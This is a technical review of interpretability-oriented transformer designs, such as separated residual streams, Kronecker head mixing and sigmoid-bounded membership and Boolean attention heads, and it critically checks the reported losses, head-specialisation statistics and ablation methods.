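In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind on Hyper-Connections, a design that gives a transformer several parallel residual streams and learned matrices for mixing them. The design was built for performance, and its streams have no assigned roles. The researchers trained a 781-million-parameter version with four streams. Working on one layer at a time, they set two streams to zero, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the predictions this repaired.

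Streams 0 and 2 could largely replace each other. Restoring stream 0 repaired 81% of the damage from losing both, and restoring stream 2 repaired 75%. For streams 1 and 3, the figures were less balanced, at 67% and 82%. Streams 1 and 3 also had fairly similar contents, so similarity was a poor predictor of how much the model relied on each one.

*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) found that one stream often came to dominate and that, after the early layers, the mixing matrices mostly stayed close to the identity matrix, which leaves every stream unchanged. The researchers then fixed most of these matrices at the identity and trained only those in every sixth layer. They concluded that ordinary training often leaves the mixing nearly unused. A similar experiment on the Dual-Stream Transformer could show whether the model needs its routing tables.

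### What the restrictions cost

Kerce and Fox compared four configurations with a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens and three passes through the training data. Loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Attention mixing | Feed-forward mixing | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | |
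| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

Percentage changes in the loss are hard to judge because the loss is a logarithm. Kronecker mixing raises the loss by 0.06, which means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 6%. The increase of 0.20 in the last row corresponds to a fall of 18%.

Kronecker mixing did slightly better than independent mixing, with less than a thousandth as many weights in the relevant matrices. Neither is a special case of the other, so this suggests that exchanging whole slices between heads helps at least as much as rearranging the numbers inside them. But the difference is only 0.02, and Kerce and Fox report one loss per configuration, with no spread across repeated runs.

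Unlike an ordinary transformer, the model in the dense row still has two streams, so the abstract's figures of 2.5% and 8% cover only the mixing. Kerce and Fox measured the effect of splitting the stream in a separate experiment, with a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, one pass through the data and Kronecker attention throughout. The loss was 2.58 with one stream, 2.67 with two, and 2.66 with the token stream frozen. Splitting the stream thus raises the loss by about 3%, slightly more than the mixing they recommend does. If the two increases simply compounded, the recommended design's loss would be about 6% higher than a standard model's, but no experiment in the paper compares the two designs directly.

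Losses from different experiments in the paper are too inconsistent to add up with confidence. A six-head Kronecker model with the small vocabulary and three passes has a loss of 2.48 in the comparison above and 2.84 in another experiment, where Kerce and Fox varied the number of heads. That gap is six times the increase in loss they attribute to Kronecker mixing.

Their companion paper includes a standard single-stream model in the same comparison. It used TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and streams of 384 numbers:

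| Model | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| One stream, dense mixing | 22.2 million | 1.811 |
| Frozen token stream, dense mixing | 21.2 million | 1.840 |
| Frozen token stream, independent attention | 18.5 million | 1.906 |
| Frozen token stream, independent attention and feed-forward | 13.4 million | 2.102 |

The most restricted transformer's loss was 16% higher than an ordinary transformer's, twice the 8% increase in the other paper's abstract. The text and settings also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

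The most restricted model is also 40% smaller, and smaller models usually predict less well. Kerce and Fox did not enlarge the restricted models to make up for the lost weights, so the table doesn't show how much of the higher loss comes from the restriction and how much from having fewer parameters. The same uncertainty affects their conclusion that feed-forward layers benefit more than attention from mixing across heads. Making the feed-forward layers independent raised the loss more than making attention independent, but it also removed more parameters.

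A later paper, *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026), did match model sizes, comparing one stream with two at the same vocabulary and parameter count. It counted the independent directions in which changing the stream at a middle layer would noticeably alter the predicted words if the model decoded that layer directly. An ordinary model had only about eight such directions out of 516, and separating the streams added as many as 22 more. The extra directions could make it easier to steer a model by adding a vector to its stream, but the count doesn't measure how much separation worsens prediction.

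Adding a second stream doesn't always make prediction worse. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (2026) gives a billion-parameter transformer one stream for summarising the text so far and another for predicting the next token, which lowered the loss by 0.02 to 0.03. The second stream adds computation during training but removes nothing from the attention values. The Dual-Stream Transformer probably predicts worse because of what its heads can no longer copy, rather than because it has two streams.

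### Sharpening the attention

Kerce and Fox also wanted to know whether their models learn discrete algorithms, in which a head picks out one token, or depend on blending several. They took trained models and multiplied all the attention scores by a factor $\alpha$ before the softmax:

$$A_{ij}(\alpha) = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\alpha\, \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

This raises the ratio between any two attention weights to the power $\alpha$. If a head splits its attention 60 to 40 between two tokens, $\alpha = 2$ makes the split about 69 to 31, and $\alpha = 16$ gives the first token 99.8%. A model that depends on the original blend should then fail badly.

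All the models in this test had frozen token streams and received no further training.

| Attention mixing | Loss at α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = 16 | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.98 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 20% |
| Kronecker | 1.84 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 16% |
| Independent | 1.87 | 1.96 | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.38 | 27% |

None of the models collapsed, and Kerce and Fox report that the models' text stayed coherent. They infer that the models had learned discrete algorithms that don't depend on soft blending.

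The dense model survived the test too, and by a wider margin than the independent one, so restricted mixing isn't needed to produce whatever the test detects. If survival measured how discrete a model is, the independent design, which Kerce and Fox consider the more interpretable, would be the least discrete of the three. The test also didn't include a single-stream model, so it can't show that separating the streams made any difference.

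A head can pass the sharpening test without selecting any particular token. In the Tracr program that computes the fraction of tokens equal to "x", a head attends equally to every token so far. Its scores stay equal when they are all multiplied by 16, so sharpening would not change its output, even though the head only averages. A trained head is unlikely to have perfectly equal scores.

It is also unclear how much the loss would have to rise to count as a collapse. The Kronecker model's loss rose by 0.30, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 26%. On simple text, a model might predict many words from the current token alone and keep a tolerable loss even if its heads attended to the wrong places. Comparing the sharpened models with ones whose attention was uniform or scrambled would show how high the loss gets when attention fails. Kerce and Fox attribute the rise in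 loss to overconfidence and think the heads still find the relevant tokens. They could check this by softening the final probabilities and seeing whether most of the rise disappears.

The sharpening test gives only mixed evidence that Kronecker mixing has an advantage over the dense model. At a sharpening factor of 8, the two models have equal loss, and at 16 Kronecker's is lower by 0.02. Kerce and Fox also report areas under the loss curves of 97.2 for Kronecker and 99.8 for dense, but these can't be right for the losses they list. Over a range from 1 to 16, an area of 97.2 implies an average loss of about 6.5, and no loss in the test exceeds 2.4. Joining the listed points with straight lines gives areas of about 30.9 for Kronecker and 30.8 for dense. Kronecker does better when the area includes only the increase above each model's starting loss, at 3.3 against 3.8.

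They attribute this lead to the routing tables. They suggest that when sharpening makes one head choose badly, other heads can compensate through the learned connections, but they didn't test this by altering the connections. If it is true, it also weakens the argument for discrete algorithms, because a model might keep working because its heads compensate for one another, even when many individual choices are wrong.

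Ordinary transformers can learn to work with very few attention connections. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models while penalising every connection between two positions and holding the loss close to its original value. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The extra training was essential, because keeping only each position's strongest few connections in a finished model breaks its performance, according to Draye and colleagues.

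## Do heads in separated-stream models have distinct jobs?

Splitting the residual stream limits what heads can copy, but it doesn't assign any head a particular task. In *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox argue that heads specialize anyway, with some following position and others following meaning. Their main design, the Late Fusion Architecture, keeps the token and context streams separate until the output. This separation applies only to where components write, since queries, keys and feed-forward layers still read both streams.

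### Four models and a frozen stream

Kerce and Fox compare their four TinyStories models, each with six layers of six heads. The first is a standard transformer, and the second has a frozen token stream. The Late Fusion model has a frozen token stream and independent attention, and the most constrained model also has independent feed-forward layers.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Position-dependent heads | Highest position score in the last layer | Effect of suppressing those heads (Cohen's d) |
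|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2 million | 1.8114 | 3 | 0.058 | −0.298 |
| Frozen stream, dense mixing | 21.2 million | 1.8399 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Late Fusion | 18.5 million | 1.9063 | 7 | 0.276 | −0.158 |
| Most constrained | 13.4 million | 2.1019 | 5 | 0.032 | −0.672 |

The second model would show the effect of freezing the stream alone. Kerce and Fox state that this model develops no specialised heads, but they give no head scores for it.

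The frozen stream contains only the token embeddings. In "Tim saw a key and a box", it holds one vector for "key" and one for "box", and swapping the two nouns would swap the vectors without changing them. An appendix describes position as living in this stream and meaning in the other. The equations imply something different, since an embedding identifies a word, along with whatever the model has learned about its meaning, and is the same wherever the word appears. (Another appendix first prints a version of Late Fusion in which attention does write to the token stream, and then states that the model uses the frozen version.)

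A head that follows position must therefore do so through its queries and keys, which the design leaves unrestricted.

### Finding the word a pronoun refers to

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing, as "She" and "Sarah" do in "Sarah and Tom went to the park. She played." For each head, Kerce and Fox counted how often the pronoun attended most strongly to the right word. The best head in the Late Fusion model, head 3 in layer 4 (both numbered from zero, with layer 5 the last), was right 48.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the best head in the standard model.

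The dataset has only 29 instances, drawn from 13 prompts. A score of 48.3% is 14 out of 29, and a single answer changes the score by 3.4 points, more than twice the gap between the two models. A score of 46.9% is impossible with 29 instances but matches 15 out of 32, so the two heads may not have been tested on the same instances.

Picking the best of 36 heads also inflates the score. If every head independently had a 30% chance of being right on each instance, the chance that at least one got 14 or more right would be about two in three. That assumption is a little generous, since only 12 heads in the Late Fusion model scored above 30%. The standard model had only seven such heads. If the constraints concentrated coreference in a few heads, the standard model should have had more of them than the Late Fusion model.

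A percentage like this should also be compared with the score of a simple rule. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) compared the heads of BERT, an earlier Google language model, with rules such as choosing the nearest earlier mention. One head scored more than 10 points higher than a rule based on matching words and came close to a system of several rules. Kerce and Fox report no such comparison. Always choosing the nearer noun would be right half the time on pairs of sentences that contain the same two nouns in both orders.

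The Dual-Stream paper also reports that head 3 in layer 4 scores 48.3%. Kerce and Fox compare this with 25–30% across the heads of a dense model, which makes the specialisation look much stronger than the comparison with 46.9% does. They also describe the training text as grade-school materials instead of TinyStories. Two separately trained models are unlikely to have the same best head with the same accuracy, so the two papers probably report the same experiment, and one of them probably misdescribes the training data.

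#### Matching heads between models

Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary. Even two copies of the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting points, can have the same function in differently numbered heads. Finding out whether the standard model has a counterpart to head 3 in layer 4 therefore takes more than checking the head with the same number.

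In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead paired each head with the one in the other model whose attention patterns were most similar. They trained up to 50 copies of each small architecture. In an eight-layer design, the average similarity of the best matches was about 1.0 in one early layer but only 0.70 in a middle one. A specialised head in a single trained model could therefore be an accident of that training run. Kerce and Fox give one set of head scores per architecture and don't report how much the scores vary across runs.

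### Heads that follow position

To separate position from meaning, Kerce and Fox used pairs of sentences such as these:

- Tim saw a key and a box. He used it.
- Tim saw a box and a key. He used it.

They count "key" as the right answer in both, because it is a tool and the box is a container. People use boxes too, so the sentence makes "key" more likely but not certain.

The Token-Position Dependence Score measures how much a head's attention to a target changes when the target moves. Suppose "key" is farther from "it" in one sentence than in another. When reading from "it", one head gives "key" 20% of its attention in both sentences. It scores zero because its attention doesn't depend on position. Another head gives "key" 5% in the first sentence and 35% in the second, so it scores high. Kerce and Fox call heads that score above 0.075 "recency heads".

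The maximum scores in the abstract, 0.276 for Late Fusion and 0.058 for the standard model, cover only the last layer. The standard model has three heads that score above 0.075, one of them in the last two layers. That head must be in layer 4, because no head in layer 5, the last layer, scores above 0.058. This conflicts with the paper's claim that position signals in the standard model dissolve by the third of the six layers.

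Five of the seven position-dependent heads in the Late Fusion model are in the last two layers, which differs from the standard model. This difference is hard to attribute to the frozen stream because the most constrained model has the same frozen stream but no position-dependent heads in those layers.

Heads in the Late Fusion model depended more on position than heads in the standard model, with an average score of 0.061 against 0.032, although Kerce and Fox also conclude that the design steers models away from positional shortcuts and toward meaning.

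#### The stability percentages

The evidence for that conclusion comes from a second measure, which counts a head as "stable" on a pair of sentences if it prefers the same noun in both orders. Kerce and Fox report average stability of 42% for Late Fusion, 19% for the standard model and 11% for the most constrained one, based on three pairs of nouns.

These percentages have different denominators. An appendix gives the Late Fusion ratios as 0.50, 0.27 and 0.50, with three to six stable heads per pair, which implies 6 of 12, 3 of 11 and 6 of 12 heads. The standard model's ratios are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.125, with one stable head per pair, which implies 1 of 4, 1 of 5 and 1 of 8. Both models have 36 heads, so the calculation omits most heads in both models and more in the standard model.

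If none of the omitted heads were stable, using all 36 heads as the denominator would favor Late Fusion, which would average five stable heads compared with one. Even so, 42% is weak evidence of attention to meaning, because a head that picked one of the two nouns at random in each sentence would pick the same noun both times half the time.

### Switching off the position heads

If position and meaning are separate, turning off the position heads should leave the preference for tools over containers intact. Kerce and Fox multiplied the outputs of those heads by zero and measured a preference score, which is based on how much attention goes to the tool and to the container. They report the change as Cohen's d, which is normally

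$$d = \frac{\text{average score after} - \text{average score before}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The abstract contrasts −0.158 for Late Fusion with −0.672 for "baselines", but the second figure belongs to the most constrained model. The standard transformer's figure is −0.298. The smallest and largest effects both come from models with frozen streams, so separating the streams can't by itself explain why Late Fusion's effect is small.

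The Late Fusion model also lost a larger share of its preference:

| Model | Preference before | Preference after | Share lost | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | 0.0058 | 0.0008 | 86% | −0.158 |
| Most constrained | 0.0201 | 0.0068 | 66% | −0.672 |

Its preference was tiny to begin with, and the most constrained model still had a slightly stronger preference after losing its position heads. The Late Fusion effect is small partly because its scores varied more, with a standard deviation of about 0.032, compared with 0.020 for the other model (calculated by dividing each drop by d).

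A deeper problem is that the score measures attention weights instead of predictions. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) explains that zeroing a head's output changes the queries, keys and values of later layers. Zeroing a head can't change attention in the same layer or an earlier one. Layer 5 is the last attention layer, so zeroing a head there can't change any other head's attention, even if the model's predictions depend heavily on that head.

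Most of the suppressed heads in the Late Fusion model are in the last two layers, although one table lists all seven in layer 5, which has only six heads. In the most constrained model, the suppressed heads are in layer 2, with three attention layers after them. Suppressing heads would therefore tend to do less damage in Late Fusion even if position and meaning were equally entangled in both models.

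In a further test, Kerce and Fox suppressed only the head with the highest position score, and the preference in the Late Fusion model rose by about 0.002. If that head was the layer-5 head with the score of 0.276, the rise can't have come from the head's effect on other heads, so it must come from how the preference score counts the suppressed head itself.

The paper lists suppressing random heads as a control but reports no results for it. It is also unclear which sentences the intervention used. The paper describes them as a subset of the coreference data, with 12 pairs and 58 instances "after filtering", but the full dataset has only half that many instances.

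A fair comparison also requires zeroing heads before the output matrix mixes them together. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found existing code that instead zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output after this mixing. In GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way were almost uncorrelated (0.057) with those of removing the heads correctly, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. The same mistake would do little harm in a Late Fusion model, where each head's output stays in its own slice, but in a standard model it would remove a mixture of all the heads.

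### Removing a whole stream

In the Dual-Stream paper, Kerce and Fox tested the streams themselves, using a model in which attention still writes to the token stream.

| Change to the trained model | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | |
| Token stream set to zero | 3.89 | 36% |
| Token stream replaced with random vocabulary embeddings | 3.65 | 28% |
| Context stream set to zero | 3.12 | 9.5% |

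The table shows that random embeddings did less damage than zeros, perhaps because the model had never encountered a stream of zeros in training. The text states the reverse, "28% versus 36%", and infers that the model relies on specific learned structure in the token stream. The model may well rely on such structure, but this comparison doesn't support the claim.

Kerce and Fox take the gap between 36% and 9.5% as confirmation that the two streams have separate functions, with the token stream essential and the context stream a refinement. But the token stream contains the embeddings as well as the attention outputs, so setting it to zero also removes the words themselves. Setting the context stream to zero removes only what the feed-forward layers added. A fairer comparison would keep the embeddings and remove only the attention outputs.

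They also don't specify when during the run they removed the stream. If it had been zero from the start, the model would have received no information about the words. A loss of 3.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 49 for the correct token, which seems far too high for a model that can't see the text and has a vocabulary of thousands. They probably removed the stream later, after other components had already read the words.

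### What would show that a head has one job

A head's attention pattern can suggest what its job is, but it doesn't show that the model uses the head for that job. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) examines four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. The test sentences were like "The woman by the window is", followed by a word that suits either the woman ("amused") or the window ("dusty"). The model averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 means it continues as if the woman were the only noun and 0 means it continues as if the window were. When Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, the average fell to 0.72, so the model still usually treated the woman as the subject.

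They did the same to random sets of four heads. The random heads had a larger effect than the subject heads in 12% of simulations on this measure, and in 3.5% on a second measure that used the probabilities of all possible next words. The subject heads may have some special influence, but much less than their attention patterns suggest.

Researchers can identify coreference heads by their effect on predictions. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) wrote 300 openings such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a likely next word, and 300 in which "her bike" replaces "her sister", which makes "them" unlikely. They copied individual heads' outputs from the second kind of sentence into the first and measured how much the probability of the plural pronoun fell. They used attention patterns only after this step, to work out what the influential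 heads were doing.

An effect on one task still doesn't show that the task is the head's job. Huang used half of the examples to choose the five heads that mattered most for copying a repeated word, then tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. But the heads also affected an unrelated arithmetic task, and the evidence that they mattered more for copying was weak and became weaker in a larger replication. The model may need these heads for many things. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a head in a four-layer model that does different things in different contexts, and ablating such a head shows only that it is important.

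*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case that a head has a single job, based on a head in GPT-2 small studied on ordinary web text. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. Keeping only this behaviour and replacing the rest of the head's output with averages preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. The figure covers the head's whole range of use, including text where the proposed job never comes up.

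Most heads may not have a single job. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into 12 kinds, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. Only one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. Merging the 12 kinds into four broad families made 191 heads nearly pure, so whether a head appears to have one job depends partly on how finely the jobs are divided.

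Broad specialisation doesn't need separate streams either. *TinyStories* (2023) examined an ordinary one-layer model with 16 heads and found a seemingly clear division between heads that attend by distance and heads that attend by meaning. Kerce and Fox credit much the same division to their architecture.

A convincing test of head 3 in layer 4 would start with hundreds of sentences whose continuation depends on what the pronoun refers to. After "He used it to", for example, "unlock" is more likely if "it" means the key, and "carry" is more likely if "it" means the box. Researchers could choose the head using half of the sentences and, on the other half, replace its output with what it produces when "it" refers to the other noun. If the head's job is coreference, the model's predictions should shift toward words that fit the other noun, and they should shift more than when the same replacement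 is made in other heads in the layer. Coreference should also account for most of the head's effect on ordinary stories, and a similar head should appear when the model is trained again. To attribute the result to the architecture, researchers would need to run the same tests on the standard model and on the model that differs from it only in its frozen stream.

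## Can the content a head carries be made readable?

Knowing where a head attends does not reveal what content it copies. In an ordinary transformer, that content is a vector whose individual numbers mean nothing by themselves. Kerce and Fox restrict where the content can come from, while *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) restricts the numbers themselves.

### A value between 0 and 1

Each head in a model the size of GPT-2 small copies 64 numbers, one per value channel, from every position it attends to. A channel might hold 3.1 at one word and −0.4 at another, but these numbers have no fixed scale. Doubling every number in a channel and halving the output weights that multiply it would leave the model's output unchanged.

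Oskin's "membership head" passes each number through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$v = \sigma(W_V x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Oskin interprets the result as the degree to which a feature is present at that token. The feature is learned in training, and an analyst names it afterwards by looking at the words that move the channel's value towards 1. The rest of the head stays the same, and the change adds no weights.

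Suppose one channel responds to words about money, and the head is reading from the end of "The bank raised taxes":

| Token | Attention weight | Channel value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| bank | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.180 |
| raised | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| taxes | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.485 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.677 |

The head's result for this channel is about 0.68. The output matrix holds a list of 768 numbers for each channel, and the head adds 0.68 times that list to the residual stream. Training can set these numbers to anything, so the design makes it easier to read what a head detects, but not how it changes the residual stream in response.

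A result of 0.68 could also mean that all four tokens scored 0.68, so an analyst has to look at the individual values that the head averages. The sigmoid alone also doesn't make 1 mean "present". Because the attention weights add up to 1, a channel that held $1 - v$ instead of $v$ would carry the same information.

### A readable output that detected nothing

Oskin first tried to make each head's output readable by tying it to the table of token embeddings, so that it would decode directly into words. An analyst could then have seen which words each head was making more likely.

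The heads did write decodable outputs, but they stopped responding to the text. Oskin attributes this to word frequencies. A model that uses only how common each word is already predicts much better than one that treats all words as equally likely, and the tied output gave every head a direct way to make that improvement. Because these frequencies are the same in every context, a head could supply them by holding the same value at every position. Averaging a constant gives the same constant whatever the attention weights are, so where such a head attended no longer affected its output.

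An analyst decoding one of these heads would have found a sensible list of common words and learned nothing about the text. Oskin describes the failure without giving measurements, and the explanation is plausible but untested. The failure doesn't rule out every decodable design. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, cites Backpack models, which perform about as well as GPT-2 and build their representation of each token from vectors that decode into words.

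### Combining two features

A second design, the Boolean head, splits the 64 channels into two sets of 32 sigmoid values, $A$ and $B$, and copies two products of each pair:

$$v = \left[\, A \cdot B,\;\; A \cdot (1 - B) \,\right]$$

The products come from fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth. The first stands for "A and B" and the second for "A and not B". If $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.2$, the products are 0.18 and 0.72.

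The head multiplies before it averages, so it detects "A and B" only when both features are present in the same token. Suppose "king" has $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, and "France" has $A = 0$ and $B = 1$. A head that attends equally to the two tokens gets 0 for "A and B", although its context contains both features.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, had already used the same two products in place of some ordinary neurons. A later version of that layer adds units with a short memory. If $M_t$ is the sigmoid value at position $t$, the unit outputs

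$$E_t = \max\left(M_t,\; \gamma E_{t-1}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. One such unit has a value of 0.84 on "turning" in "turning them into". At the median learned rate, $\gamma \approx 0.63$, this would have faded to 0.53 at "them", which is where the model has to predict "into". Every unit started with $\gamma$ near 0.99, which would have given it a long memory, and training shortened the median half-life to about 1.5 tokens.

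Calling a unit "A and B" describes its arithmetic, but the unit may not use both features. If $B$ stays at 0.5, both products are half of $A$. In the version without memory, Oskin found fewer than ten pairs out of 4,608 that passed a strict test for using both features, almost all of them in the first layer.

Several earlier designs changed a transformer's arithmetic to make it easier to read. In the softmax linear unit (SoLU), described earlier, suppressed neurons could still carry mixtures of concepts. Codebook features, as Oskin summarises them, force the residual stream into a small set of discrete codes, so an analyst can list the texts that trigger each code. Bilinear layers replace the neuron's nonlinear function with a product of two weighted sums, $(w_1 \cdot x)(w_2 \cdot x)$, which lets an analyst work out from the weights alone how pairs of inputs interact. They most resemble the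 fuzzy layer, but their factors can be any positive or negative number, so neither factor can be read as a degree of presence and there is no equivalent of "not B". The fuzzy layer's bounds also change what a network can learn. When Oskin trained small networks to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, one fuzzy layer could handle 8 bits, one ordinary layer 6 and one bilinear layer 2. With four layers, the bilinear network also reached 8.

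### Pushing channels towards 0 or 1

A sigmoid channel can still hover around 0.5 on every word. To discourage this, Oskin adds up to two penalties to the training loss, summed over all tokens and channels:

$$0.001 \sum |v| \;+\; 0.003 \sum v(1 - v)$$

The first term encourages sparse firing by penalizing any channel value above 0. It would have little effect on ordinary values, because the model could shrink them and enlarge the output weights to compensate. The second term pushes values toward 0 or 1. It is largest at 0.5, where $v(1-v) = 0.25$, falls to 0.09 at 0.9, and is 0 at both 0 and 1.

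Membership heads did best with both the sparsity and decisiveness penalties, but Boolean heads did not, because "A and B" is already rare. If $A$ and $B$ are each on for 10% of tokens, independently, both are on for only 1%. The sparsity penalty made these products even rarer, and many hardly ever fired. Oskin therefore recommends only the decisiveness penalty for Boolean heads.

That penalty can also switch channels off. The follow-up paper writes its average, for a channel with mean $\mu$, as

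$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{Var}(v)$$

A useful detector that is fully on for 10% of tokens has $\mu = 0.1$ and a variance of 0.09, so its penalty is 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. A dead channel, always at 0, also has no penalty and is easier to learn. When Oskin applied the penalty throughout a model with Boolean attention and a fuzzy feed-forward layer, only 2% of the feed-forward $A$ and $B$ values still responded decisively to the text. A further penalty on channels with very low variance raised this to 25%. Letting each unit learn its own blend of fuzzy and ordinary arithmetic raised it to 78%.

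### How many channels are selective?

For the attention experiments, Oskin trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on one pass through a collection of web text. A channel counts as selective if its variance is at least 0.003 and more than half of its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1. It counts as constant if its variance is lower than that. The table gives the percentage of selective channels:

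| Bounded heads per layer (of 12) | Sparsity penalty | Decisiveness penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 membership | 58 | 53 | 57 |
| 12 membership | 44 | 46 | 59 |
| 6 Boolean | 60 | 44 | 38 |
| 9 Boolean | 62 | 48 | 45 |
| 12 Boolean | 60 | 56 | 54 |

The paper's headline range of 44% to 62% comes from the first column.

The variance test is lenient enough to pass a channel that never gets near 1. A channel at 0 for 55% of tokens and at 0.12 for the rest would pass, with a variance of about 0.0036. Something like this seems to happen in the model with 12 membership heads and both penalties, where only 0.1% of values exceed 0.9. A channel that switches cleanly between 0 and 1 has to be on for at least 0.3% of tokens to pass. If all the selective channels (59% of the total) did this, at least 0.18% of all values would be near 1. That is more than the 0.1% observed, so at least some of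 these channels must be passing on intermediate values. Oskin treats a scarcity of high values as a sign that Boolean heads have died, but recommends the settings that produce it in membership heads.

In every design, selective channels became more common with depth, reaching 70% to 95% in the later layers. Oskin contrasts this with a common belief that heads respond to little besides punctuation and position. In the seventh layer, one channel fired most on "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", another on "businesses" and "taxes", and a third on "everyone", "users" and "politicians". About half of the channels had a clear theme. One channel without a clear theme fired on "regardless", "going", "the" and "not".

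#### The cost in language ability

Oskin compared the models with an ordinary transformer on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The ordinary model scored 25.4% on LAMBADA and 80.7% on BLiMP. Across the 15 combinations in the table, the bounded models scored 21.4% to 27.3% on LAMBADA and 77.7% to 80.7% on BLiMP. Oskin considers most of these differences too small to interpret because each model was trained only once.

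Oskin (2026), in the later paper *Through the Looking Glass*, trained an ordinary model of about the same size eight times, which helps show how much scores vary by chance. The five runs that converged properly scored between 24.8% and 27.4% on LAMBADA. Nine of the 15 bounded models fall below that range, including all six in which every head was bounded. Bounding every head probably lowers LAMBADA scores slightly.

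The other three ordinary runs ended with noticeably worse predictions but looked more readable. All three scored higher than all five good runs on Oskin's measure of how well a feed-forward unit's weights identify the words that activate it. A high readability score from a single run could therefore be partly a result of poor training.

### Explaining the word "worst"

Oskin then combined Boolean attention with the fuzzy feed-forward layer, making a quarter or half of that layer's units fuzzy. These models scored between 24.5% and 26.6% on LAMBADA. Oskin trained two of them for a second pass through the data, after which they scored about 26%, compared with 27.5% for the ordinary model.

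The attention was less readable than before. Only 30% to 35% of its channels were selective, and nearly all the channels in the early layers were constant. Oskin suggests that the feed-forward layers had taken over the early, local work. In the follow-up model with the variance penalty and learned blends, half of the attention values were selective, but the early layers still had fewer, with 18% in the first six layers against 78% in the last six.

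The main demonstration uses the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", and one combined model gives "worst" a probability of 83% as the next word. Oskin divided the logit for "worst" among the heads and feed-forward units. About three-quarters came from attention heads and fuzzy units, and the rest from ordinary neurons. The three-quarters figure counts all attention as readable, including the constant channels.

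One of the largest contributors was a unit in the last layer that promotes "most", "greatest" and "best", and ranks "worst" ninth out of 50,257 tokens. Another, in the ninth layer, promotes "not", "instead" and "less", and ranks "worst" 39th. Oskin summarises the prediction as the intersection of "superlative" and "negation", but the two contributions are just added to the logit, and no unit in the explanation computes their intersection.

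The labels also describe what the units write, which the design doesn't restrict. The first unit detects something much stranger. Both of its inputs respond to determiners (words such as "the" and "my"), and it computes "A and not B" from them. Oskin doesn't claim to know why this leads to superlatives, but argues that the operation wouldn't have been visible at all in an ordinary neuron.

The example provides little evidence about bounded attention values, because no head contributed more than 0.77 to the logit, while the feed-forward contributions reached 2.14. Oskin also found a similar pair of concepts, "superlative" and "negative", by decoding the outputs of the feed-forward layers in an ordinary transformer.

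### Mixtures that break down

Models with 6 or 12 membership heads per layer trained normally, but those with 9 membership heads and 3 ordinary ones failed at depths of both 4 and 12 layers. The 12-layer run improved for about 16,000 steps, then got steadily worse until Oskin's monitoring software stopped it at step 30,250. By then, between 68% and 99% of the bounded channels in the third, fourth and fifth layers were stuck near 0 or 1, where training barely changes a sigmoid's output. In two of these layers, the ordinary heads were writing vectors more than 100 times as large as those from the bounded heads.

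Oskin thinks the three ordinary heads had to carry everything the other nine could not represent, and that the growing outputs of those three pushed the bounded heads further towards 0 and 1. The measurements fit this, but they come from a single point about 14,000 steps after the trouble began, so they can't show which problem started first. A combination of nine Boolean heads and three ordinary ones trained without difficulty.

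The fuzzy feed-forward layer had a similar limit. Models completed training when up to half of the layer was fuzzy, but training failed after about 136,000 steps when three-quarters was fuzzy, and after 16,000 when all of it was. By September 2026, Oskin had successfully trained entirely fuzzy layers in all eight runs. The new recipe includes a training term that controls how closely each layer's contents align with the final prediction.

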